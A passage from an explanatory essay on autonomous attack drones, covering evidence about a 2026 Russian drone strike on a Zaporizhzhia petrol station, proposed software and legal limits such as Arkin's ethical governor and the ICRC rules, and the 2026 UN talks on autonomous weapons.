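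| Finding | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The drones had no antennas | No pilot was steering by radio | A pilot steering through a cable, or preset coordinates |
| None of the group of about six sent radio signals | The same | The same |
| They carried cameras and small Nvidia computers | Software was using the pictures | Navigation, or following a target that a pilot had chosen |
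| Readable code listed kinds of object to attack | The drone could pick a target by itself | Little, if officials have described the code correctly |

A drone without any link to a pilot cannot be following a target that the pilot has just marked. If investigators are also right that no cable was involved, the drone was either using its camera to navigate to fixed coordinates or looking for a target. Investigators can tell which only by examining its code.

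Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told Kramer that the Nvidia computer "is the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The code is surely better proof, because Nvidia's computers have turned up in several Russian weapons, and CSIS reports that every mass-produced version of the Molniya has some basic machine vision.

Outsiders have checked the hardware but not the code. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the debris of two unexploded drones. The reporters photographed the computers inside, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. Meduza points out that the published photographs do not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Officials say they read the computer from that attack too, but they have an obvious interest in the story, and nobody has published the code.

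Still, their account is specific, and Ukraine had found similar wreckage before 6 July, so there is good evidence that Russia sent drones to Zaporizhzhia that choose their own targets. The evidence that one of them killed these three people is less direct, and the claim about what it had selected in its last seconds is an informed guess.

Investigators were lucky that the computer was not encrypted. If Russian engineers encrypt the next version, investigators may find a camera and a computer in the wreckage without learning what the drone was programmed to find. The Bakhmut test left even less to examine. Small Wars Journal notes that drones flying without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes it harder to check whether an attack was lawful and easier to deny that it happened.

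### Did the machine's choice kill them?

It is harder to show that letting the drone choose its target caused the deaths. A drone flying to fixed coordinates could have hit the same wall, and a pilot aiming at the same tanks would have endangered the same people. People made the most important decision before launch, when they chose to attack a petrol station in a city.

But without a pilot, nobody could see a young woman running on the video and turn the drone away. Even with a pilot, the chance of that may have been small, since Russian air attacks have killed thousands of Ukrainian civilians. The attack would not have been safer if the software had worked perfectly. If the drone had flown around the building and hit a full propane tank, it might have killed more people.

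### Claims to be first

Bondar called the Zaporizhzhia attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports a slightly broader claim from experts, who believe these are the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. Both claims are only about Russia, and there are earlier reports of other forces' drones attacking by themselves.

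The best-known reported case is from Libya. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces allied with the Libyan government had used drones, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel said the drones were programmed to attack without a data connection to their operator, but that is poor evidence that they did so. The panel did not establish that one had killed anybody while working that way, and the manufacturer said that an operator had to approve each attack.

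CSIS describes a more troubling case from May 2025. Seven Russian drones of another type, the V2U, reportedly left their planned mission after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked together. If software made that decision, Russia was letting drones choose targets near civilians more than a year before Zaporizhzhia. But V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 still contained modems, so an operator might have redirected the group in May. Ukraine did not recover versions without any outside link until that autumn.

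Firstpost's *Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how to attack Russian military* relays a 2025 report that three Ukrainian drones flew to a Russian position and coordinated with one another to decide when to strike. If people had picked the position, the drones chose only the timing, which is a narrower decision than choosing a target.

Video can also mislead. Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of a Russian Lancet drone attacking a naval drone told CSIS that the Lancet's final approach looked more like the work of a pilot than of software. Nobody can yet say with confidence which attack was the first in which drones chose their own targets, and even the people who launched them may have no way of knowing.

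### What people decided beforehand

In both Ukrainian cases, people fixed a place and a category of target before launch:

| | Near Bakhmut, 2024 | Zaporizhzhia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Place | An area at the front line | One petrol station |
| Category of target | Everything found there | Probably propane tanks |
| What the drone decided | Which people and vehicles to attack | Which object at the station to attack |
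| Known rule about bystanders | None | None |

Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators in Zaporizhzhia "selected a target category, not a victim". A category is a rule set in advance, and it can be strict. The drone may have had permission to attack only one kind of object at one address, which is far narrower than "everything" in an area, but it killed three people who were not in the category.

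This is possible because such a rule depends only on the object. In the notation used earlier, R(X) contains "attack" whenever situation X includes a propane tank in the right place. The rule permits the same attack even if a woman is standing beside the tank, but an explosion harms anyone within range, whether or not they resemble the target.

Engineers could add a condition that forbids an attack when the software detects a person within a certain distance. This would help, but it would not protect anyone the camera cannot see, such as a cashier indoors or a driver in a parked car. Cruise's taxi similarly failed to detect a woman underneath it. An armed drone also needs a fallback action for when it aborts an attack, and over a city it may have nowhere safe to come down.

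The place and hour of an attack are easier to control. Suppose an average of three people are within range of an explosion at a petrol station on a busy afternoon, and they come and go independently. The chance that nobody is there at a given moment is e⁻³, or about 5 per cent. If the average falls to 0.2 in the middle of the night, the chance rises to 82 per cent. The attack's planners can work this out without relying on the drone's camera, and they can also see that a petrol station in a city is a bad place to test a weapon at any hour.

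### Which categories make good rules

Some target categories are better than others because the features a sensor can detect are closely related to what makes something a lawful target. A missile that homes in on military radar targets equipment that civilians seldom have, and a camera can often recognise a military truck. But a propane tank looks the same whether it supplies an army or a family's cooker, and the category "person" includes soldiers, medics, civilians and anyone trying to surrender.

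Under Kokhanovskyy's "everything" rule, a drone doesn't have to tell people apart because it treats them all as targets. The rule is safe only if the area contains nobody the attacker must spare. People can sometimes establish that civilians have left a stretch of the front line, but they cannot establish that no soldier there is wounded or will try to surrender when the drones arrive. Like the aircraft in Sparrow's example, the drone could kill soldiers who were trying to surrender.

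The place also determines how often a good category goes wrong. Imagine software that recognises 95 per cent of military trucks but mistakes 5 per cent of civilian trucks for military ones. At the front, with 100 military trucks and two civilian ones, about one attack in a thousand would hit a civilian truck. On a road behind the lines with ten military trucks and 100 civilian ones, it would be about one in three:

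5 / (9.5 + 5) ≈ 34 per cent.

Patriot's criteria for missiles similarly failed in Iraq because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered the missiles. Testing the accuracy of the drones' software on one battlefield therefore does not show how safe the same software would be over a city.

An ordinary shell can't detect what it will hit, so some experts who spoke to Kramer argue that armies should eventually be required to put AI in their weapons. A drone that called off its attack whenever it detected a child could be safer than artillery, even if it failed to detect some children. But that benefit depends on a rule for calling off the attack, and there is no public evidence that either the Bakhmut drones or the Zaporizhzhia drone had one.

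### Stated policies and newer reports

UNITED24 Media reports that Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous attacks and requires a person to verify the target in the final stage. It also reports that the country has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons. According to Tom's Hardware, officials at the June press event mentioned talks with companies about relaxing the ban.

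Ukraine has also kept testing such drones. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just lost his job as defence minister, said in an interview for Kramer's *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (2026) that Ukraine had carried out strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea with a drone that chooses its own targets. The drone had no radio link to a pilot and was not in mass production. The strikes broke the ministry's ban unless the ban exempts tests. As of late August, Meduza knew of no reported deaths from the strikes.

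The Straits Times' *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), an opinion article, mentions a larger operation in June, in which Ukraine "reportedly" used autonomous Hornet drones to hit many targets around Mariupol without human intervention. This is hard to reconcile with Fedorov's account, unless people had already selected the targets. In October, Ukrainian soldiers told Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026) that people still make the decision to attack. This may well be true of most missions, even if it was not true of the tests.

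Russia has resisted new binding rules at the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The Ukrainian news agency УНН reported in September 2026, in *США та росія послабили правила для бойового ШІ*, that Russia and the United States had weakened draft rules by removing a requirement for a person to check the target before a strike. CSIS describes Russia's domestic approach to regulating AI as deliberately soft.

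Some development takes place outside the armed forces. In September the AI company Anthropic reported that freelance developers in Russia had used its model Claude to work on software for a swarm of autonomous attack drones, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Anthropic did not link the developers to an attack, but a defence ministry's rules may not apply to freelancers until an army adopts what they have built.

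## Limits proposed for autonomous weapons, in software and in law

The people who launched drones near Bakhmut and at Zaporizhzhia specified a place and a category of target and, as far as anyone knows, nothing else. Engineers, philosophers and lawyers have proposed much fuller limits. A program inside the weapon could block a particular attack, or a commander could write detailed orders for the hours when the weapon is out of contact. Treaties and military regulations could bar armies from using some of these weapons at all.

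### The ethical governor

The best-known software proposal is the "ethical governor", which Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, described in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. It is a separate program that sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out. Just as the governor on a steam engine cuts the steam when the engine runs too fast, Arkin's program can block an attack or change how the weapon carries it out, but it never proposes one.

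Suppose an armed drone's software proposes to attack a lorry. The governor first gathers evidence about what the sensors have identified, how certain the identification is, what is nearby and the mission's orders. Then it checks the attack against a list of prohibitions. Some, such as the ban on attacking hospitals, come from the laws of war and stay in its memory permanently. Others, such as a ban on firing outside a marked zone, apply to one mission. If the attack would break any prohibition, the governor blocks it.

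The governor next checks for an obligation, meaning at least one order that requires an attack on this kind of target, such as an order to destroy ammunition lorries on this road. If there is no such order, the governor blocks the attack even though nothing forbids it, so objects that nobody considered beforehand are protected by default.

Finally, the governor estimates civilian harm. It compares the available weapons, aiming points and firing positions, discards those too unlikely to destroy the target, and picks the least harmful of the rest. It permits the attack only if the expected harm is below a ceiling, which is higher for more important targets. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

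| Option | Chance of destroying the lorry | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Large bomb | 95% | 2.0 |
| Small missile from the north | 80% | 0.3 |
| Small missile from the south | 75% | 0.1 |
| Machine gun | 40% | 0.05 |

If the drone needs at least a 70 per cent chance of success and the ceiling is 0.2 deaths, only the missile from the south passes. If a bus then pulls up beside the lorry and adds one expected death to every option, the drone holds its fire. The whole rule is that the drone may fire only if

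p = 0, o ≥ 1 and h ≤ H,

where p is the number of prohibitions the attack would break, o is the number of obligations that call for it, h is the expected civilian harm and H is the ceiling.

Arkin's group tested a prototype governor in simulation. One scenario came from a real event in 2006, when an American drone filmed Taliban fighters at a funeral in Afghanistan. The governor blocked the simulated attack, as the rules required, because the fighters were in a cemetery. It could apply the rules only because it had the cemetery's correct location.

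Arkin thinks such robots could eventually behave better than soldiers, because they feel no fear or anger and need not shoot to protect themselves. *Warfare* (2026), a short reference entry, cites research suggesting that up to 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Investigators could learn of such incidents from a weapon's log, if its owners kept one and let them read it.

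### Orders for a weapon out of contact

In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt proposes an "advance control directive" for weapons that people cannot contact. The commander would authorise some actions and forbid others for a stated period. Devitt borrows the idea from medicine, where patients have used advance care directives since the 1970s to say which treatments, such as tube feeding or resuscitation, they would refuse if they became unable to decide.

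The commander would prepare by working through many simulated missions with lawyers, engineers and other experts. The simulation would slow down a fast system, such as a defence against cyberattacks, enough for people to follow each decision, and speed up a slow one, such as a submarine drone on a long patrol, so that nobody's attention wandered. The finished directive would describe the machine and its weaknesses, the conditions and missions it covers, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and the records the machine must keep. It would also state which decisions the manufacturer is responsible for and which are the commander's responsibility.

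Limits on autonomous weapons could also cover inaction. Devitt asks whether an uncrewed vessel that passes a stranded boat should help the people on board if doing so would reveal the vessel's position. Arkin's governor does not address this case because it only screens attacks.

Devitt argues only that any army with good grounds to use an autonomous weapon ought to write such a directive first, not that armies should use these weapons. Devitt acknowledges ample evidence that care directives in medicine fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and few conversations are detailed enough to cover what actually happens. Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to a few functions they are able to plan for, and that the machine will not reconsider the agreement. But the agreement may need to be reconsidered when the fighting moves into a village.

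The analogy is weakest on consent. A patient accepts risks to their own body, while a commander signs for risks to other people who have not agreed to them. Devitt points out that commanders also face risks, including legal responsibility and lasting psychological harm. Those risks give commanders a reason to be careful, but they do not replace the civilians' consent.

The medical rules about information carry over better. A patient's signature counts for little if the doctors left out important facts, and the same should be true of approval from a commander who does not know how the weapon fails. In one of Devitt's examples, a sensor identifies an enemy truck with 95 per cent confidence, but the object is a set of cardboard wheels that the enemy put there as a decoy. A commander who has never heard of this problem may think that 95 per cent is good enough.

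### Judgements that resist coding

The ceiling on civilian harm is the hardest part of Arkin's design to defend. The laws of war forbid an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Software can estimate harm in deaths, but military advantage has no unit, and there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other. The advantage can also change within hours, and the drone may have no information about the events that change it. For example, destroying an ammunition lorry may save many soldiers if the lorry is on its way to a battle, but hardly any if the two sides are about to agree a ceasefire.

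International courts ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded, and commanders have to make the assessment themselves. They can do part of it beforehand by setting H close to zero for any weapon that is out of contact, which leaves very little civilian harm to weigh. The weapon will then pass up many lawful targets, and it will still kill civilians whom its sensors miss.

Some situations don't fit the governor's method. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) includes a US colonel's example from Afghanistan. Taliban fighters are shooting at American soldiers from the roof of a small apartment building, and nobody knows whether there are families inside. The soldiers can destroy the building, approach it and aim at the fighters, or withdraw. To calculate the expected harm of destroying the building,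 a governor would need the probability that it is occupied, which no sensor there can supply. The governor also could not suggest withdrawing, since it evaluates only proposed attacks. Van Diggelen and colleagues think the legal principles themselves offer little guidance here, so programming is not the only difficulty.

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) adds a mathematical objection. It describes a choice with a right answer that no program can always find. In the example, terrorists have tampered with the software that drives convoys of cars, causing deadly crashes. Army drones land on suspicious vehicles and read their software. A drone must use deadly force if the software is malicious, and must not if it is harmless.

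The proof starts from Alan Turing's result that no program can always determine whether any given program will eventually stop on a given input. Suppose such a program, C, existed. Somebody could then write a program D that takes a program's text, uses C to predict whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. D runs forever if C predicts stopping, and stops if C predicts running forever. When D is given its own text, C's prediction about D is therefore wrong in either case, so C cannot exist.

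A drone that could always recognise malicious code could also tell whether any given program will eventually stop, which no computer can do for every program. If someone adds an instruction to crash the convoy at the point where a program would stop, the altered program is dangerous only if the original stops. Englert and colleagues prove that the drone still couldn't always recognise malicious code even if it knew that the program always finishes quickly, because it would have to consider infinitely many possible inputs.

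This is correct, but it matters less in practice than it may seem. The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every possible program, but it allows one that is right about most and sometimes answers "unknown". If the drone holds its fire whenever the answer is "unknown", the theorem gives no reason to expect it to kill people in a harmless convoy, though some malicious convoys will get through. Englert and colleagues accept that the impossible cases may be rare, and they do not claim that a human could solve them.

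They would prefer that nobody develop such weapons, but if anyone does, they recommend mandatory formal verification, with a proof that a computer can check. This avoids the theorem's limit because checking a finished proof is much easier than analysing an arbitrary program. Engineers could verify a governor this way, since people wrote its rules, but the proof would not stop a trained network from misclassifying a bus as a lorry and passing that error to the governor.

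### What the law demands before an attack

International humanitarian law places its duties on people. Its most detailed rules are in a 1977 treaty, the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified the treaty but accepts many of its principles as binding custom.

Whoever plans an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and must not launch the attack if the expected harm would be excessive. They must warn civilians if circumstances permit. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Nobody may attack soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. The treaty also requires governments to review whether any new weapon would be illegal to use.

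None of this forbids making a decision early, and gunners have long fired at places they could not see. But an autonomous weapon may attack hours after anyone last looked at the evidence, which makes several of these duties harder to meet. Suppose a commander confirms that an abandoned farm is empty of civilians, and that families seeking shelter arrive there at random, once every two hours on average, and stay. Even if the commander's check is equally good in both cases, the chance that the farm is still empty is e^(−1/12), or about 92 per cent, after ten minutes and e⁻², or about 14 per cent, after four hours.

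The duty to cancel an attack is the hardest to meet when no one is supervising the weapon, because it depends on somebody noticing that the facts have changed. Engineers can program a weapon to break off an attack, but only in response to changes that they anticipated and that its sensors can recognise.

Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a choice between "prior control", which gives people more time to deliberate, and "realtime control", which gives them better information. They recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance while keeping the ability to adjust them at the last minute. This is good advice when operators can reach the weapon by radio, but jamming, one of the main reasons armies want autonomous weapons, prevents last-minute adjustments.

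### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the Geneva Conventions, proposed new rules in 2021. It would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would also prohibit those that target people. For the rest, it proposed these restrictions:

| What the rule would restrict | Proposed limit |
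|---|---|
| Targets | Only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks |
| Duration, area and scale | Small enough for a person to judge the effects of a specific attack |
| Situation | Only where there are no civilians or civilian objects |
| Supervision | People can intervene in time and switch the weapon off |

The ban on targeting people is the most controversial part. It addresses the risk that a camera will not recognise a wounded or surrendering soldier, but it would still allow a weapon to destroy a tank with its crew inside. It would also prohibit some uses that may be lawful now, such as sending drones against soldiers in an area that every civilian has left.

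The limits on area and duration are the easiest to apply. A weapon can follow them with a clock and a map, just as a robotaxi can stay off the freeway, and investigators may be able to check afterwards whether it did. The restriction on situations would have ruled out the attack on the Zaporizhzhia petrol station, regardless of what the drone's software could recognise.

The supervision rule is harder for armies to accept. Read strictly, it excludes any weapon that keeps attacking after jamming has cut its link to a human supervisor. Governments that want autonomous weapons mainly because they can keep attacking despite jamming would give up most of the benefit.

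### The experts' text of September 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. In 2023 the members told a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted a text by consensus on 4 September 2026.

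The text defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "combination" of weapons and other technology "operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target with deadly results while no operator steps in. Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this definition leaves important questions open. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required a "functionally integrated combination", which suggested that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it.

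The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the new wording means the same as the old. Sari doubts this. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, a second may confirm it and any of several weapons may attack it, and the combination can change from one attack to the next. Anything that could contribute might then be part of an autonomous weapon, and governments might have to review its legality on that basis. This makes it harder to set rules in advance, because it may not be clear until the attack which machines the rules apply to.

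In den Bosch summarised the rest of the text at a meeting the following week, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text affirms that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and requires human judgement and control to ensure that their use complies with that law. It lists ways to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and requires that people be able to understand the weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. It also covers responsibility and accountability.

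Earlier versions contained more safeguards, but American and Russian diplomats had several deleted on the last day, according to a Washington Post investigation relayed for China's Xinhua news agency by 谭 (2026) in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. The deletions included requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics, and that a person review targets chosen by AI before a strike. Each of the two countries brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, says the rewriting took place in the final 15 hours of the talks.

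The newspaper relied on anonymous sources as well as documents, but Austria said much the same in public. Its delegate told the meeting that important paragraphs had been removed and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Even so, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the text a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

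### The Pentagon's own directive

The United States sets out its rules in Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person does not have to approve each attack, since a commander might exercise that judgment by choosing the weapon, the area and the hours of an operation.

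The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. This rule combines an operating domain with a fallback action and a duty to escalate. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some systems are exempt, including supervised ones that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks, and the deputy defense secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

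In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to these rules within 90 days, but the government had not published one by late September. Xinhua noted that several of the directive's provisions resemble those the diplomats deleted in Geneva. The administration may already have been planning to drop them at home, or it may object only to rules it cannot later change by itself. Either way, a directive that one government can rewrite within 90 days gives other countries little assurance.

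### Geneva, November 2026

The convention's members met from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the experts' text. Beforehand, a group of 50 states led by Ireland called for a strict mandate to negotiate, with 25 days of talks in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Guardian. At the conference, seven countries, including Ireland, Austria and Brazil, pressed hardest for a binding treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to such a treaty.

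The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the proposal shrank:

| When | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Work on an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
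| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| 3.30 a.m. on Saturday | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The session ended just before 5 a.m., according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that governments will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. That decision will also require consensus.

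Russia was the clearest opponent. It rejected the word "negotiate", and its delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to agree to any negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary norms and, in Løvold's account, helped weaken the text during the week. It is less clear whether the United States would have blocked a mandate alone, because Russia's refusal meant it never had to.

The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the result as a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. They have done so before, with the treaties against anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both, and they would probably stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons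 at first, although it would concern their weapons most.

### Is existing law enough?

Russia argued against new rules at the September meeting. Its delegate said that humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, that nobody has given a convincing reason for further restrictions, and that such weapons could help armies comply with the law. Russia agrees that people should control them but wants each state to decide how. The United States also largely favours leaving controls to individual states.

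The argument for relying on existing law has some merit. The existing rules protect civilians whatever weapon the attacker uses, so they do not go out of date when the technology changes. A ban has to define what it forbids, and the experts needed three years to agree on a definition that lawyers already dispute. *Warfare* adds that it is difficult to regulate machines that may look very different in five years. A new treaty also might not restrain a government that ignores the present law.

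Existing law forbids excessive harm and requires feasible precautions, but it does not specify the limits that matter for autonomous weapons, including how long a weapon may search, over how large an area, and how recent the last human check must be. Each government sets these limits for itself, often in secret. Austria warned that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law.

A limit on the hours or area in which an autonomous weapon may operate would work like a speed limit. Careless driving is illegal everywhere, but countries still set speed limits because a number is easier to follow and enforce. Similarly, hardly anyone disputes that existing law applies to autonomous weapons, but this does not show that it is enough.

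### Making a decision and carrying one out

Many supporters of a treaty want it to guarantee "meaningful human control", a phrase that is popular partly because it is vague. Van Diggelen and colleagues define it fairly precisely. People must make all the moral decisions, meaning any that affect human values such as safety, privacy or freedom. They must also have enough time and information to make them, which the Patriot crew lacked.

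A machine may still carry out a moral decision that people made earlier. Van Diggelen and colleagues use three naval examples, which leave progressively more to the machine:

| Weapon | What people decided | What is left to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Guided torpedo | To sink this ship | How to reach it |
| Mine that listens for ships | To sink any ship with a certain sound | Whether a passing ship matches |
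| Armed vessel with no crew | To neutralise threats | What counts as a threat |

The torpedo only carries out a decision, while the armed vessel comes close to making one, because "threat" could mean many things. Van Diggelen and colleagues do not think anyone can draw a clear boundary between carrying out a decision and making one, and would have experts judge how much freedom the machine has to interpret its orders.

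The distinction helps to show who is responsible, since a commander who orders an attack on one identified ship is responsible for the torpedo's strike. It is much less useful for judging whether the decision was good. An order to attack everything in an area leaves a drone almost nothing to interpret, so a drone that obeys carries out the human decision more faithfully than one that tries to spare civilians, but it may also make its commander responsible for a massacre. Meaningful human control therefore has to come with limits on what people may decide, such as those the ICRC proposed.

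Devitt prefers the term meaningful human *command*, which would make a commander answerable for a weapon without requiring constant control over it. This suits weapons that operate out of contact, but the safeguard then depends on the quality of the decision before launch and on whether anyone later holds the commander responsible for it.

### Who may set the limits

The company that supplies the software may also want limits. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that its model Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two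 to one, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. An army has good reason not to want a supplier to change its software during a war. It could prevent this by using a locked version, as the FDA required for the eye device, but that would not settle whether a supplier may prohibit certain uses in the contract. A supplier often knows best where its product is unreliable, but it is a private company that voters cannot remove if it sets the wrong limits.

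The American and Chinese leaders discussed military AI when they met in Shenzhen that November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that President Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said AI should remain "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement. A written version would still need to define "involved", because soldiers were involved in the decision to shoot down the Tornado in 2003.
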